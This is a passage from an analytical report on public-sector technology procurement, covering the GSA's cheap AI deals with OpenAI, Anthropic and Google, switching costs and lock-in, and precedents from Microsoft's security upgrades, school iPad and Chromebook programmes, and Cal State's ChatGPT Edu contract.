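Other companies charged less. Elon Musk's xAI offered its Grok models for 42 cents per organisation, which GSA advertised as the lowest price and longest term so far, and Perplexity, an AI search company, charged 25 cents. Microsoft gave agencies a free first year of Copilot, its office assistant, according to GSA's *OneGov IT* page. A saving of 5 cents would not decide an agency's choice of supplier, so the sellers competed through extras. The xAI offer included engineers to help agencies connect the product to their work. Google's included free set-up of secure environments in its cloud, according to *Transforming Federal AI Adoption* (Khalsa, 2026), published on the website of Carahsoft, the reseller that handled many of the orders.

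The low prices didn't cover everything agencies might have expected. OpenAI included unlimited use of its advanced models for only 60 days, and a purchase guide from Carahsoft listed credits for those models and support packages as paid extras. GSA had said that agencies would get Anthropic's frontier, or most advanced, models, but Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative* page limited the offer to the base versions of Haiku and Sonnet, which were smaller than Opus, Anthropic's most capable family at the time. GSA's list later gave the price as $1 per user instead of $1 per agency. At that rate, a department with 50,000 staff would pay $50,000, still a tiny fraction of the usual price.

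GSA also announced no price for the second year. Weeks before the three main deals expired on 30 September 2026, the agency had not answered questions about renewal from the trade news site FedScoop. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) gathered the terms from Carahsoft's pages. Google's customers would have to renew at a price per user, OpenAI's subscriptions would not renew automatically, and Anthropic's page did not indicate what would happen. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, had said in December 2025 that he did not think the next price would be $1, but that he expected companies to justify the new price with figures on use and cost.

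The new terms came one at a time. The table shows them as of late November 2026, according to GSA's *Buy SI* page ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term GSA now often uses for AI). Developers bill by the token, which is a short piece of text.

| Product | August 2025 | Changes in 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | $1 per agency for a year | New 27-month deal from 1 October | 50% off tokens until December 2028 |
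| Claude (Anthropic) | $1 per agency for up to a year | Extended to 31 October, then a new deal | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
| Gemini (Google) | $0.47 per agency | Extended in September and again in November | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| USAi (GSA's own platform) | Free | Free access ended around 1 September | Platform fee plus the cost of use |

OpenAI's deal has no minimum order or spending commitment and waives the usual licence fee of $15 per user per month. It also covers state, local and tribal governments, bringing the number of eligible public employees to about 23 million, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). Anthropic first kept its old price for another month (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*), then offered 40% off, also with no minimum. Google's old offer expired on a Sunday in November,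 and GSA's website showed the extension two days later (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

Paying by use makes budgets harder to plan. Wilkinson (2026), *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, cites the analyst firms Gartner and Forrester. Gartner warns that vendors do not explain clearly how they count and bill tokens, and Forrester says that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review their consumption regularly. An agency that paid $1 in 2025 has a year's experience of how useful the tools are but may have little idea what its usage will cost.

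USAi gives agencies models from several companies in one place, so they can change models without moving their staff to a new product. GSA began charging for it a month before the first vendor deals were due to end. Will (2026), in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*, reported that GSA gave no details of the new fee. USAi now costs agencies more than Gemini or Grok, which could push those watching their budgets towards a single company's product, though GSA has to pay for the models somehow.

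### What GSA counts as savings

GSA calculates that OneGov has saved the government about $1.68 billion, including about $1.4 billion from AI agreements that gave roughly 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools. GSA did not explain in its announcement what spending it compared the new prices with.

GSA's $1.4 billion in AI savings comes to $400 per employee with access. Commercial AI platforms usually cost $20 to $35 per user per month, or $240 to $420 a year, according to a competitor's legal challenge that *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals* (Bell, 2025) summarises. GSA therefore seems to have compared its deals with the cost of buying a full-price licence for everyone with access. It may have calculated the savings differently, for instance by counting several products per employee, but it would be hard to reach $1.4 billion without including many people for whom no agency would have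 bought a licence.

A better baseline is what agencies would have spent without the deals. If they had bought licences for a quarter of those employees at the same prices, the saving would be about $350 million. The other employees' access may still have been valuable, but it did not save money that agencies had planned to spend.

The figures also leave out later costs. In the two-year example, counting only the first year would show a saving of 54, although the buyer saves nothing over the two years. GSA could avoid this by reporting each agency's total spending on a product over several years, including the promotional year.

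### Whether agencies became locked in

The prices of ChatGPT and Claude rose after a very cheap first year, as the switching-cost model predicts, but prices also rise at the end of any free trial. Lock-in means that switching costs keep a buyer with a supplier it would otherwise leave, and its sign in the model is that existing customers pay more than new ones. The published terms do not show this, since state and local governments, which were not eligible for the $1 deals, now get the same discounts as federal agencies that have used the products for a year.

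Agencies also have alternatives. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all still want their business, and three products on GSA's list cost less than a dollar until early 2027. Because there are no minimum orders, an agency can stop using ChatGPT or Claude without paying a penalty. Some agencies already use several tools, which makes it much easier to move work between them. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal staffing, keeps access to four, and more than 70% of its employees use large language models, according to Jamison (2026), in *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement*.

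The cost of a given level of AI performance is also falling several-fold a year, which makes lock-in less harmful to buyers but harder to notice. Suppose *c* drops from 100 in the first year to 20 in the second, while *s* stays at 60. The current seller can then charge up to 80, which is below the first year's cost but four times what the service now costs to supply. A percentage discount can hide a high markup in the same way, because the seller sets the list price. The 2026 deals fix the discounts for more than two years, but the announcements include no promise that list prices will fall as costs do.

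Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who commented on GSA's AI clause, thinks the main danger is dependence that comes from habit. She told FedScoop that "most people just stay with whatever it is" because moving is so troublesome, and gave her own saved Claude projects as an example. In a March 2026 paper, she argued that the government's bargaining power would be gone by renewal. The renewal terms were better than she had warned, at least on paper, since two sellers offered large discounts without asking for any commitment. Nobody has published what agencies paid in the first months.

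Habit can also tie an agency to AI in general rather than to one company. If staff feel they cannot work without a chatbot but can use any of three, the sellers still have to compete on price, though the agency is less able to decide that it does not need the product at all. In a Thomson Reuters survey that FedScoop cites, 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools their organisation had not approved. Officials considering cancelling a licence would have to expect some staff to carry on with personal accounts, where the agency has no control over its data.

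Early on, Edwards (2025) argued in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement* that the $1 deals would concentrate power in OpenAI and Anthropic and leave the government dependent on them if their systems failed or leaked data. The number of sellers has grown since then, which weakens the argument about concentration. Her concern about data still applies, because each extra supplier gives attackers another possible way in. FedScoop reported that agencies' technology chiefs were mostly positive about the early deals. At $1, however, they had little reason to complain about the price.

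In the winter of 2026–27, an agency can pay half price for each use of ChatGPT or 47 cents for a package of Gemini tools. If it used both in 2025 and stays mainly with ChatGPT, it either thinks ChatGPT is better or finds switching too difficult or expensive. GSA could help show which explanation is right by publishing each company's orders and usage before and after 1 October, along with agencies' ratings of the products. It has published little beyond the total of more than 120 orders that an official mentioned in May.

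In October 2026 FedScoop reported on questions about a no-bid award from the Department of Health and Human Services to Anthropic. Such an award does not prove that a cheap offer created lock-in, since the product may have been the only one that met the need. Evidence of lock-in would appear in the department's written justification. If that document gives the staff's existing use of Claude as a reason for not inviting rivals, the promotional year affected the purchase. The same test would apply to a no-bid award to OpenAI, Google or any other vendor.

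### Microsoft's free security upgrades

The clearest federal precedent involves security software. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, investigated it in 2024, partly through interviews with eight former Microsoft employees. In the summer of 2021, after hackers linked to Russia, China and Iran had broken into federal systems, President Biden asked technology companies for help. Microsoft's chief executive promised $150 million in technical services. The company also offered agencies a free upgrade for up to a year from its G3 office software licence to G5, which has stronger security tools and a retail price nearly 60% higher.

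Microsoft had offered agencies a free year of one security tool not long before, but fewer took it up than it had hoped. This time it sent consultants into the agencies to install the software and train staff. Former salespeople said that the aim was to make the upgrade hard to remove before the free period ended, and that managers forecast which customers would start paying. Salespeople also advised agencies to save money by dropping rival security products, which the bundle made redundant.

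The advice saved agencies money at first but made switching vendors more expensive, because an agency that had cancelled its other security contracts would have had to buy those products again. According to the former salespeople, every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military branches, was paying for G5 after its renewal in 2022 or 2023. Many civilian agencies upgraded too.

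Steve Faehl, Microsoft's federal security leader, defended the offer. He said the company was answering an urgent government request, that it had no guarantee of later sales and that agencies were free to use other vendors. In his view, customers kept the upgrades because they worked well. The Defense Department said it had tested several vendors' products and followed procurement law, but it would not name the products. Its chief information officer at the time said the department did not favour Microsoft and knew that the software worked.

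The account is strong evidence of what Microsoft's sales staff intended. Several people described the plan independently, though most spoke anonymously, and one who gave his name now works for a competitor. The account is weaker evidence that the free year caused the later purchases. Agencies had resisted the upgrade for years because of its price but bought it soon after the free offer, which suggests that the offer mattered. But they had also just been hacked, and Faehl says the attack convinced them that their existing protection was inadequate. The best test would be to check how many agencies that turned the offer down later bought G5 anyway.

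Christopher Sagers, a professor of antitrust law, told ProPublica that the offer might illegally exclude competitors, because it made the product hard to remove before rivals had a chance to bid. Microsoft replied that it had designed the offer to avoid antitrust problems, and at first said that the White House had reviewed the deal for such concerns. Tim Wu, the presidential adviser who took the company's call, said he had approved nothing. Microsoft then withdrew the claim about the review and described the call as informal. ProPublica later reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, was looking into how the company bundles its office, security and cloud products.

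In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) treats Microsoft's earlier offer as a warning about the cheap AI deals. The comparison fits some products better than others. An agency can run three chatbots side by side, but it would rarely run two complete security systems on every computer. Copilot is closer to the earlier offer because it works inside office software that agencies already have. In 2026 GSA's list still included a 70% discount on upgrading from G3 to G5, along with a free first year of Copilot. AI agents that staff build with one company's tools could also become hard to move, since each relies on that company's software and on connections to the agency's files. As agencies use more of these agents, the cost of switching will probably rise.

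### The law on gifts and free services

US law limits gifts to officials more strictly than free products for agencies. Federal employees generally may not accept a gift worth more than $20 from a company that does business with their agency. The Antideficiency Act, a law on federal spending, bars agencies from accepting voluntary services except in emergencies, partly so that nobody can work without a contract and then ask Congress for payment. But government lawyers have long allowed free services if the provider agrees in writing not to ask for payment. An agency usually also needs permission from Congress to accept gifts of money or goods, because they would add to the budget Congress set.

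Companies can structure an offer to fit these rules. According to Microsoft, its consultants worked under written agreements for free services, and the software upgrades counted as a 100% discount on agencies' existing contracts. The OneGov prices of $1 or less make each order a sale under an existing GSA contract, so the rules on gifts hardly apply.

James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, argued to ProPublica that Microsoft's upgrades might still have broken the rule that government employees may not accept anything of value from a company seeking government business. He compared the offer to a car maker lending an agency a fleet for a year in the hope of selling it one. The rule normally covers meals, tickets and other personal benefits, and he knew of no case that had applied it to an offer like Microsoft's. Without such a case, his argument is mainly a reason for Congress or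 the rule-writers to clarify the rule.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, also contains a warning to officials about "buying-in", which means offering a price below cost in the hope of recovering the loss later through higher prices or follow-on contracts. Buying-in is not illegal in itself. Officials traditionally guard against it by getting prices for later years along with the first price, while the sellers are still competing. The August 2025 announcements included no prices for later years.

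Ask Sage, a competitor that sells an AI platform to the government, protested the OpenAI and Anthropic deals within days of their announcement and later added Google's. It filed with the Government Accountability Office, which reviews disputes over federal contracts. According to Bell, Ask Sage argued that the prices were unrelated to the market, that offering a cheap first year without giving later prices would reduce competition, and that some of the services lacked required security approvals. A decision was due in November 2025. The offers continued after that date, and Google's and xAI's are still available. Ask Sage had an obvious commercial interest, but FedScoop was still asking about the missing prices nine months later.

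None of these rules limits what a vendor may charge after the free period, so a buyer that wants a limit has to put it in the contract.

### Terms that make it easier to leave

A price cap makes the buyer's costs predictable but usually raises the first-year price. In the two-year example, a contract that caps the second-year price at 120 lets the seller recover only 20 that year, worth 18 today. Sellers would then offer 82 for the first year instead of 46, and the total in today's money would still be 190. The cap also lets the buyer compare offers fairly, including one from a smaller firm that cannot afford an initial loss. Officials who want to announce a $1 deal may not welcome the higher first-year price.

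Reducing the cost of switching has the same effect on prices. If *s* falls from 60 to 20, the prices again become 82 and 120. The buyer can also leave more cheaply for other reasons, such as a security failure or a better product elsewhere. The most common contract term that reduces switching costs is a right to export data. For a chatbot, a useful export right covers saved projects, instructions, usage records and the agents that staff have built, in formats that other products can read. A right to download only documents does little to help an agency switch if its work depends on fifty custom agents.

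Cloud companies also charge customers for moving data out. Microsoft's OneGov offer waives these fees, and Google's halves some of them. Both terms lower *s*, which shows that large vendors will accept such conditions when bargaining with a big buyer. GSA's March 2026 draft clause would have given the government export tools and an irrevocable licence for the length of the contract, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Vendors could not have withdrawn a product mid-contract, but agencies would have had no right to keep using it afterwards. Tillipman (2026) agreed in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* that weak exit rights and dependence on vendors were real problems, but objected that the draft tried to solve too much in one clause.

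Avoiding minimum orders and automatic renewal also helps, and the newer deals do this fairly well. They do less to make switching vendors easier. A contract can require the old vendor to keep a service running for some months while the agency switches, at a price agreed in advance. GSA could also require companies to publish their renewal prices as a condition of joining OneGov, which would cost the government nothing and let agencies budget for renewal before the first term begins. The best time to ask for these terms is before the first order, while vendors are still competing for the contract.

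Agencies can do some of this themselves. An office that uses one chatbot can run a sample of its regular work through another every few months and record how long switching would take and what would break. This would give it an estimate of its own *s* for when the vendor proposes a new price. Institutions outside the federal government often have less bargaining power, and universities have paid very different amounts for similar licences.

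## What earlier school technology deals show

Schools bought tablets and laptops in bulk and used free online services long before vendors offered them chatbots. Many of those deals ended years ago or have since changed, so their outcomes are known. The best-documented deals are not typical, because journalists and auditors mostly examine purchases closely after something has gone wrong.

### Los Angeles and the iPad, 2011–2017

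In 2013 the Los Angeles school district, the second largest in the United States, began a programme to give tablets to its teachers and all of its roughly 650,000 students. The estimated cost, including network upgrades, eventually passed $1 billion, which the district planned to raise through bonds. In June 2013 the school board chose Apple from thirteen bidders, with the publisher Pearson as subcontractor for English and maths courses preloaded on the iPads. The first contract was worth $30 million (Molnar, 2017, *Feds Drop Investigation Into Los Angeles District Over $1 Billion iPad Purchase*). The superintendent, John Deasy, cancelled the contract in August 2014.

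He did so days after the radio station KPCC published emails between district leaders and the two companies. Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD officials had close ties with Apple, Pearson execs, records show* (2014) dates the contacts to August 2011, when Deasy and two aides visited Apple in Cupertino. That December he filmed a promotional video for the iPad, and around the same time the district decided to use only iPads in a pilot at 13 schools. In May 2012 his deputy, Jaime Aquino, who had left a Pearson affiliate less than a year earlier, discussed with Pearson executives how the district could pay for their courses. Aquino wrote that they would have to "make sure that your bid is the lowest one". The early talks involved a price of about $160 million over five years, according to KPCC's first report, which the education writer Stephen Downes excerpted.

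The district opened bidding in March 2013. It required a touch screen of at least 10 inches, which seemed to describe the iPad, and gave no reason for that size. It also wanted courses newly written for the Common Core, the learning goals that California and most other states had recently adopted. Only a major publisher could promise these in time. Pearson and several of its rivals hadn't finished any, so the district judged them on a few sample lessons. These findings come from a draft report by Monica Ratliff, a board member who had led ten months of hearings, as covered in the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD report faults iPad bidding* (2014). Requiring new courses shut out firms with good existing materials, which might have cost less and which the district could have examined in full.

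The district also cut the required warranty from five years to three after it had narrowed the field from 13 bidders to three, so the ten losing bidders never had a chance to offer a price for the shorter warranty. Cavanagh (2014) reports in *L.A. School iPad Deal With Apple, Pearson Critiqued in Board Report* that, according to a district official, nearly all the bidders had regarded the longer warranty as a serious risk and had "basically doubled their price" to cover it.

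The Los Angeles school district paid $768 for each of the first 30,000 iPads, and $150 to $300 of that went to Pearson. In March 2014, eight months after the contract began, lessons and whole units were still missing in every grade. Students at three schools deleted the security filters to browse the web. The American Institutes for Research, which evaluated the programme for the district, visited classrooms in the programme's second year and saw at least one iPad in use in nearly 70% of them. In 32% of classrooms students were using their devices for music, games or social media, and in 20% they were writing a paper. *L.A. iPad Program an Ongoing Mess, Evaluators Find* (Herold, 2015) also lists delayed deliveries and the lack of a clear plan for teaching with the devices.

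In April 2015 the Los Angeles school district stopped buying iPads with Pearson's courses and asked for its money back (Molnar, 2015, *L.A. Demands Refund for iPad-Based Curricula*). Pearson admitted to early "challenges" but stood by its work. That October the district accepted a settlement of $6.45 million. Under the tentative terms, Apple would pay $4.2 million and the computer maker Lenovo would take $2.2 million off a bill, because Pearson had been a subcontractor to both (American School & University, 2015, *Settlement over iPad software could net Los Angeles district $6.4 million*). The total is within the $4.5 million to $9 million that the district had paid for the courses on its first 30,000 iPads, but the district later bought many more iPads.

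The evidence clearly shows access, the second rung of the ladder. It also shows a match, the third rung, because the pricing, training and technical support that officials discussed with Pearson resembled the later tender, according to Texas Public Radio (2014). The evidence is weaker for the fourth rung, that the companies' involvement changed the outcome. Deasy owned Apple stock and withdrew from the process once bidding opened, and no released record shows that he or Aquino steered it after that. Local prosecutors decided against charges, and federal prosecutors closed a two-year investigation in 2017 without bringing any. All three finalists offered Pearson's courses, and two of them offered iPads. These may have been the best products, or the requirements may have excluded most others.

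Deasy said the emails concerned only the pilot and a rival, Amplify, had a similar opportunity. Even if he was right, the pilot may have shaped the tender. Ratliff's report also has limits. She wrote it alone, according to LA School Report, and accused nobody of wrongdoing. She thought that, given the deadlines, it was reasonable to look for a single device, and she found that $768 was less than the retail price of the device with its courses, case and warranty.

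The district could leave the deal fairly easily because it owned the tablets. It bought laptops and other devices for some schools, and in 2017 it was still using 124,421 iPads that had cost $82.8 million. It lost more on the courses, which it had licensed for only three years and teachers had barely used.

### Maine's laptops, from 2002

Apple also supplied an earlier programme that went much better. In the late 1990s, a conversation with Seymour Papert, a computer scientist who studied how children learn, helped convince Maine's governor, Angus King, that every student should have a computer. The state invited bids and chose Apple. From 2002, Maine gave laptops to all seventh- and eighth-grade students under a four-year contract worth about $37 million.

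David Silvernail and Aaron Gritter of the University of Southern Maine found in *Maine's Middle School Laptop Program* (2007) that eighth-graders' writing scores rose by about a third of a standard deviation between 2000 and 2005, and that students who used their laptops at more stages of writing did better. Every school received the laptops at about the same time, so the study had no comparison group, and more motivated students may have used their laptops more.

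In 2013 Maine reopened its choice of school devices. Governor Paul LePage made an HP laptop running Windows the default but let schools pick from several other products. About nine in ten of the devices they ordered were Apple's. Teachers may have preferred them, or may not have wanted to replace a decade of lesson materials, and the order numbers do not show how much each reason mattered. But schools that wanted to leave Apple had a funded way to do it.

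In the public record of Maine's programme, Apple appears at the lowest level of influence, as a bidder and supplier. The idea came from a governor and an academic, and the state defined the need before it chose a company. In Los Angeles, by contrast, the superintendent appeared in an iPad advertisement more than a year before the tender.

### Trips, consultancies and ambassadors

In July 2012 Pearson's charitable foundation subsidised a conference on the new learning goals in Palm Desert, a California resort city. The Los Angeles district sent 50 employees at a reduced fee of $1,000 each, and each received an iPad "for district use". Pearson was also working with district staff on curriculum materials, and some of those staff later helped to evaluate the bids. District officials said that the conference took place before the bidding and that working with companies on materials was not unusual.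 In December 2013 Pearson agreed to pay New York State $7.7 million to settle allegations that the foundation had illegally drummed up business for the company. The conference is evidence that Pearson had access to district staff, but nobody has shown that it changed how any bid was scored.

Some companies have paid school leaders. In Baltimore County, Maryland, the superintendent, Dallas Dance, promoted a laptop for every student while taking outside consulting work. The New York Times reported in 2017 that the Education Research and Development Institute charged education companies for meetings with superintendents and paid the superintendents for feedback on products. Companies learned what districts wanted and superintendents saw products early, but companies that had not paid could not take part in the meetings.

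In 2018 Dance pleaded guilty to perjury for hiding nearly $147,000 in outside income on disclosure forms, and a judge sentenced him to six months in jail. Much of the money came from a training company that he had helped to win a no-bid contract with his district. He was not convicted of rigging the laptop purchase, and the evidence about that purchase shows only that some vendors had access that others lacked.

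Ambassador schemes recruit teachers instead of senior officials. Apple, Google and Microsoft have all run programmes that select and train teachers and give them a title, such as Apple Distinguished Educator or Google Certified Innovator. Smaller companies have offered teachers free products, T-shirts or gift cards. The teachers gain skills, contacts and some status, and the company gets promoters whom other teachers trust. Vendors use similar networks to train teachers in AI.

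In their defense, most ambassadors are unpaid, recommend products they already like and give colleagues practical help that their district doesn't provide. Gift rules mainly cover people who award contracts. A teacher who recommends an app doesn't award one, but the district may later pay for the app because its teachers already use it.

Lists of certified teachers show the first rung, that a company took part in a school's choices. A researcher could test for the fourth rung by comparing purchases over the next few years at schools whose teachers won a place in a selective scheme and schools whose teachers narrowly missed one.

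### How Google got into classrooms

Google began offering schools free email and office software in 2006. Chromebooks, laptops that run its Chrome operating system, went on sale in 2011, and in 2014 it released Classroom, a free tool for setting and collecting assignments. The National Education Policy Center, a research centre critical of Google's role, acknowledges that districts often saved a lot of money by closing their own email servers and that Chromebooks cost far less than the Los Angeles iPads. Teachers liked being able to watch students write in a shared document and to control every laptop from one screen, according to an opinion article in Education Week (2018). In the 2017–18 school year, the five digital tools that American districts used most were all Google's.

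Google also relied on teachers to spread its products. The New York Times reported in 2017 that the company had recruited teachers and administrators to promote its tools to other schools and had asked teachers to test them, largely bypassing senior district officials. Google earned money from schools partly through a management licence, which then cost $30 per Chromebook. A slide in an internal presentation from November 2020, which NBC News reported on in January 2026, described the benefit of reaching children at school: "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." Greenhalgh (2026), in *Google’s work in schools aims to create a ‘pipeline of future users,’* quotes the passage. The slide is good evidence of what some Google staff hoped for, but it doesn't show whether people who used Google's tools at school choose them more often as adults.

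For years Google also gave schools and universities unlimited free storage. In February 2021 it announced that each institution would instead get 100 terabytes to share among all its users, starting in July 2022 for existing customers. That is 200 gigabytes per account at a school with 500 accounts, which is more than most people need, but 2 gigabytes per account at a university with 50,000. Some universities were storing many times their new limit because researchers had used the free space for large data sets. They had to delete files, move them elsewhere or pay for more storage.

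The limit resembles the later price rise in the switching-cost model because it came after years of stored files had made moving expensive. But the growth in files had also made the service more expensive to run, the software stayed free for most schools, and institutions had more than a year's notice.

A buyer usually can't stop a vendor from ending a free offer unless the contract gives the buyer that right. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled in a class action that Google's contract allowed it to end the free version of Google Apps, and that doing so was not unfair under state law. Google had given that version to certain users since 2006 and discontinued it in 2022. Cooley's *Google Secures Summary Judgment in Apps Class Action* (2026) is an account by Google's own lawyers, and the case was not about schools, but the terms of free school software need the same close reading.

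Customers have sometimes won better terms. Chromebooks used to stop receiving security updates after a fixed number of years, which forced schools to discard working laptops. Consumer campaigners objected, and in September 2023 Google promised ten years of updates.

The rise of Google's tools in schools is a clear case of access on the ladder, because the company reached teachers before most districts had made any decision. It is much harder to show that this access caused the rise, since schools would probably have widely adopted cheap laptops and free software without any ambassadors.

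### Chromebooks in Helsingør, 2019–2026

In Denmark a regulator intervened after schools had adopted Google's products. In 2019 a father in the municipality of Helsingør (Elsinore) complained that his eight-year-old son's name and school were visible on YouTube. The Local (2024) reported that a friend had borrowed the boy's school computer and posted a comment from his account. About half of Denmark's municipalities were using Chromebooks, and most had handed them out with the default settings, according to DK Nyt, a news service covering local government. The complaint led to a dispute of more than six years with Datatilsynet, the Danish data protection authority.

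| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | Datatilsynet orders Helsingør to assess the risks to students |
| July 2022 | It bans the municipality from using Google's school software until the use is lawful |
| September–October 2022 | It suspends the ban and gives Helsingør and 52 other municipalities four orders |
| January 2024 | It finds that the municipalities have no legal basis for some of Google's uses of student data and gives them until 1 August |
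| June 2024 | Google agrees to stop those uses |
| Summer 2024 | Datatilsynet accepts the solution |
| January 2026 | It seriously criticises 51 municipalities over subcontractors outside the EU |

The regulator based its 2022 ban on Helsingør's own risk assessment. The municipality had not examined some of the risks of Google's role, and the contract allowed data to leave the EU during technical support without the required protection (EDPB's *The Danish DPA imposes a ban on the use of Google Workspace* (2022)). The municipalities and Google then mapped which data went where. No agreement between the municipalities and Google covered the Chrome browser or the laptops' operating system. Both came under Google's general consumer terms instead, which were between Google and each student, together with the parents.

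Datatilsynet's January 2024 decision, *Brug af Google Chromebooks og Workspace for Education*, found that municipalities could lawfully pass student data to Google so that it could provide the service and keep it secure. But the law on schools gave them no authority to pass on data for improving Google's products, measuring their performance or developing new features. Datatilsynet said that, to comply, the municipalities could stop sending the data, Google could stop using it for those purposes, or parliament could pass a law allowing it. It added that neither a supplier's market position nor its use of a standard product excused a public body from the rules.

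A week later KL, the association of Danish municipalities, asked the government for a legal basis that would let the public sector keep its digital tools. DK Nyt reported no sign that Google had requested this. By then the schools depended so heavily on Google's products that KL was seeking a change in the law that would also have benefited Google. In May three ministers promised an answer by July, but Google agreed to KL's terms first (DK Nyt), and the schools kept their Chromebooks. The regulator accepted the solution but still wanted clearer contract wording and a check on Google's subcontractors (DK Nyt, 2024).

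This case has the best evidence of a difference, the fourth rung. The municipalities had no reason to want students' data used to develop new features for Chrome. It happened because Google's standard terms allowed it and nobody had read them closely enough, and it stopped when Google changed its practice. The influence came through a standard contract instead of lobbying. The case also shows that buyers can change a large vendor's terms without leaving it, although one municipality could hardly have done so alone. Here 53 acted together under a regulator's deadline.

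The regulator concluded in January 2026 that the municipalities could have avoided the whole affair by making the usual data protection assessments before they acquired the product, according to *Nyt om persondataret i Danmark* (Goldschmieding, 2026).

### Which lessons carry over to AI

The most common pattern is that schools adopt technology before assessing it, and this has continued after the Chromebook dispute. Norway's data protection authority inspected 50 municipalities in 2025 and found that schools were using hundreds of digital tools without assessing them well enough first. On 1 December 2026, the Danish authority said it would focus more on publicly available AI tools, after companies and public bodies had reported many data breaches involving them (Datatilsynet's *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026)). A teacher can start using a chatbot in a minute,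 without the order form that a laptop requires.

Early contact with one supplier and the lack of a plan for using the product in lessons are also likely to recur, since neither depends on the technology. In Los Angeles, the lack of a plan probably harmed teaching more than the emails did. A federal review quoted by AppleInsider found no district-wide leadership on teaching with technology and criticised the heavy dependence on a single product.

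AI may differ most from earlier school technology in how easy it is to switch products. A teacher can usually type the same request into another chatbot and get a comparable answer, whereas replacing Google Classroom means moving class lists, assignments, marks and years of shared files.

As in federal agencies, switching gets harder when the chatbot is part of software the school already uses. Google's school package includes basic features of its Gemini chatbot and NotebookLM research assistant for free, and Google sells more advanced ones as add-ons. Teachers can also build custom assistants around their curriculum and share them across a district, according to EMARKETER's *Gemini goes to school*. A school that changed chatbots would lose the link to its assignments or pay for a second product while the first stays free.

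Regulators also have less time to act on AI than on earlier school technology. In Denmark, the regulator accepted a solution five years after the father's complaint, and the laptops did much the same things throughout. AI vendors replace their models several times a year, so an assessment made before purchase can be out of date by the next term. A contract can require the vendor to give notice of a new model and let the school test it first.

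A school keeps less when a chatbot deal fails than when a hardware deal does. Los Angeles still had working iPads after it cancelled its contract, but a school whose chatbot licence ends keeps only the files and settings it has exported.

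## Two university contracts with OpenAI

California has two large public university systems. California State University (Cal State) teaches about 470,000 students on 22 campuses and awards nearly half of the state's bachelor's degrees. The University of California (UC) has ten campuses, more than 300,000 students and a larger role in research. Both have bought ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's chatbot for educational institutions, for all their students and nearly all their staff. Cal State signed its first contract in January 2025, and UC announced its systemwide deal in November 2026. Cal State pays roughly ten times as much per person as UC. In both systems, professors complained that administrators had made the decision before consulting them.

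### How Cal State chose OpenAI

Cal State's chief procurement officer signed the contract on 17 January 2025, according to DeHoyos's *A dirty secret in disguise*, an opinion article in a student newspaper. Cal State agreed to pay $16.9 million for 18 months without inviting rival bids. In February its chancellor, Mildred García, announced the deal as part of a plan for an "AI-powered" university system. OpenAI called it the largest use of ChatGPT by any organisation in the world, according to Campus Technology's *California State University Launches Systemwide ChatGPT Edu Deployment* (2025).

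Most of the people who would use the product first heard of the plan when it was announced. *Cal State's War on Working-Class Education*, published by the American Association of University Professors, says that the only faculty and students who knew beforehand were two professors and one student on a committee that the university had not publicised. Martha Lincoln and Martha Kenney, the San Francisco State University professors who wrote it, campaign against the contract, but Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* also reported that the news surprised faculty and students.

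Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* describes two internal documents that NPR obtained. In the first, from December 2024, university leaders called a possible partnership with OpenAI "a huge branding opp". The second, from 2025, suggests answers to questions officials could expect. To explain the lack of bidding, they were to call the deal "essential for the success of the CSU's AI strategy", and they could add that, after research on various vendors, the university had found OpenAI "uniquely positioned to meet our needs".

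Ed Clark, Cal State's chief information officer, told NPR that the planning document showed how thoughtfully the system had chosen a vendor. He also said OpenAI was the most cost-effective way to reach more than half a million people. He may be right about the price, but that doesn't justify skipping a competition, which OpenAI would probably have won if its price was the lowest. Google and Microsoft were already offering chatbots to universities at the time.

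The documents reveal more about Cal State than about OpenAI. They show that university leaders cared about publicity and that officials had prepared a public defence of the no-bid award. The published passages do not show who first proposed the deal or whether OpenAI helped with the defence. On the ladder of evidence, they establish that OpenAI took part. They would also establish access if Cal State gave no other firm a chance to make a full offer, and the records of its vendor research could settle whether it did.

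The contract was part of a larger initiative with technology companies. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI*, names Google, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Meta among the participants. The planning papers he saw gave companies a key role, including apprenticeships that would provide "a pipeline of AI-skilled graduates". Cal State also set up an AI Workforce Acceleration Board with technology companies and the governor's office. At the launch, the university said it expected to add more companies to the board within months.

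These companies hire graduates and know which skills they need. They also benefit if a university decides that every graduate should know how to use their kind of product, and some already sell to Cal State. Local News Matters reports that the system has contracts with Adobe, Google and IBM as part of the initiative, all smaller than OpenAI's. Mills Rodrigo notes that the OpenAI contract is the only major financial arrangement disclosed, so outsiders cannot easily check whether companies that advise the university also sell more to it.

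### The survey of 94,000 people

In autumn 2025 Cal State invited its students, faculty and staff to take a survey about AI. More than 94,000 people responded, about 18% of those eligible. David Goldberg, one of the survey's authors, said that the responses represented fields of study and demographic groups fairly well, but that nobody knows the opinions of those who did not respond. People with strong views on AI, in either direction, may have been more likely to answer.

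| Response | Students | Faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical that AI benefits education overall | 65% | 59% |
| AI has had a positive effect on their own learning or work | 64% | 56% |
| AI has had a negative effect on their own learning or work | 35% | 52% |
| Worried about AI's effect on creativity | 83% | 82% |
| Worried about AI's effect on job security | 82% | 78% |
| Worried about AI's effect on the environment | 80% | 84% |

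The faculty figures for positive and negative effects add up to more than 100% because they come from separate questions, so at least 8% of faculty reported both. Goldberg said a student can use AI a lot, see real advantages and still see the harms.

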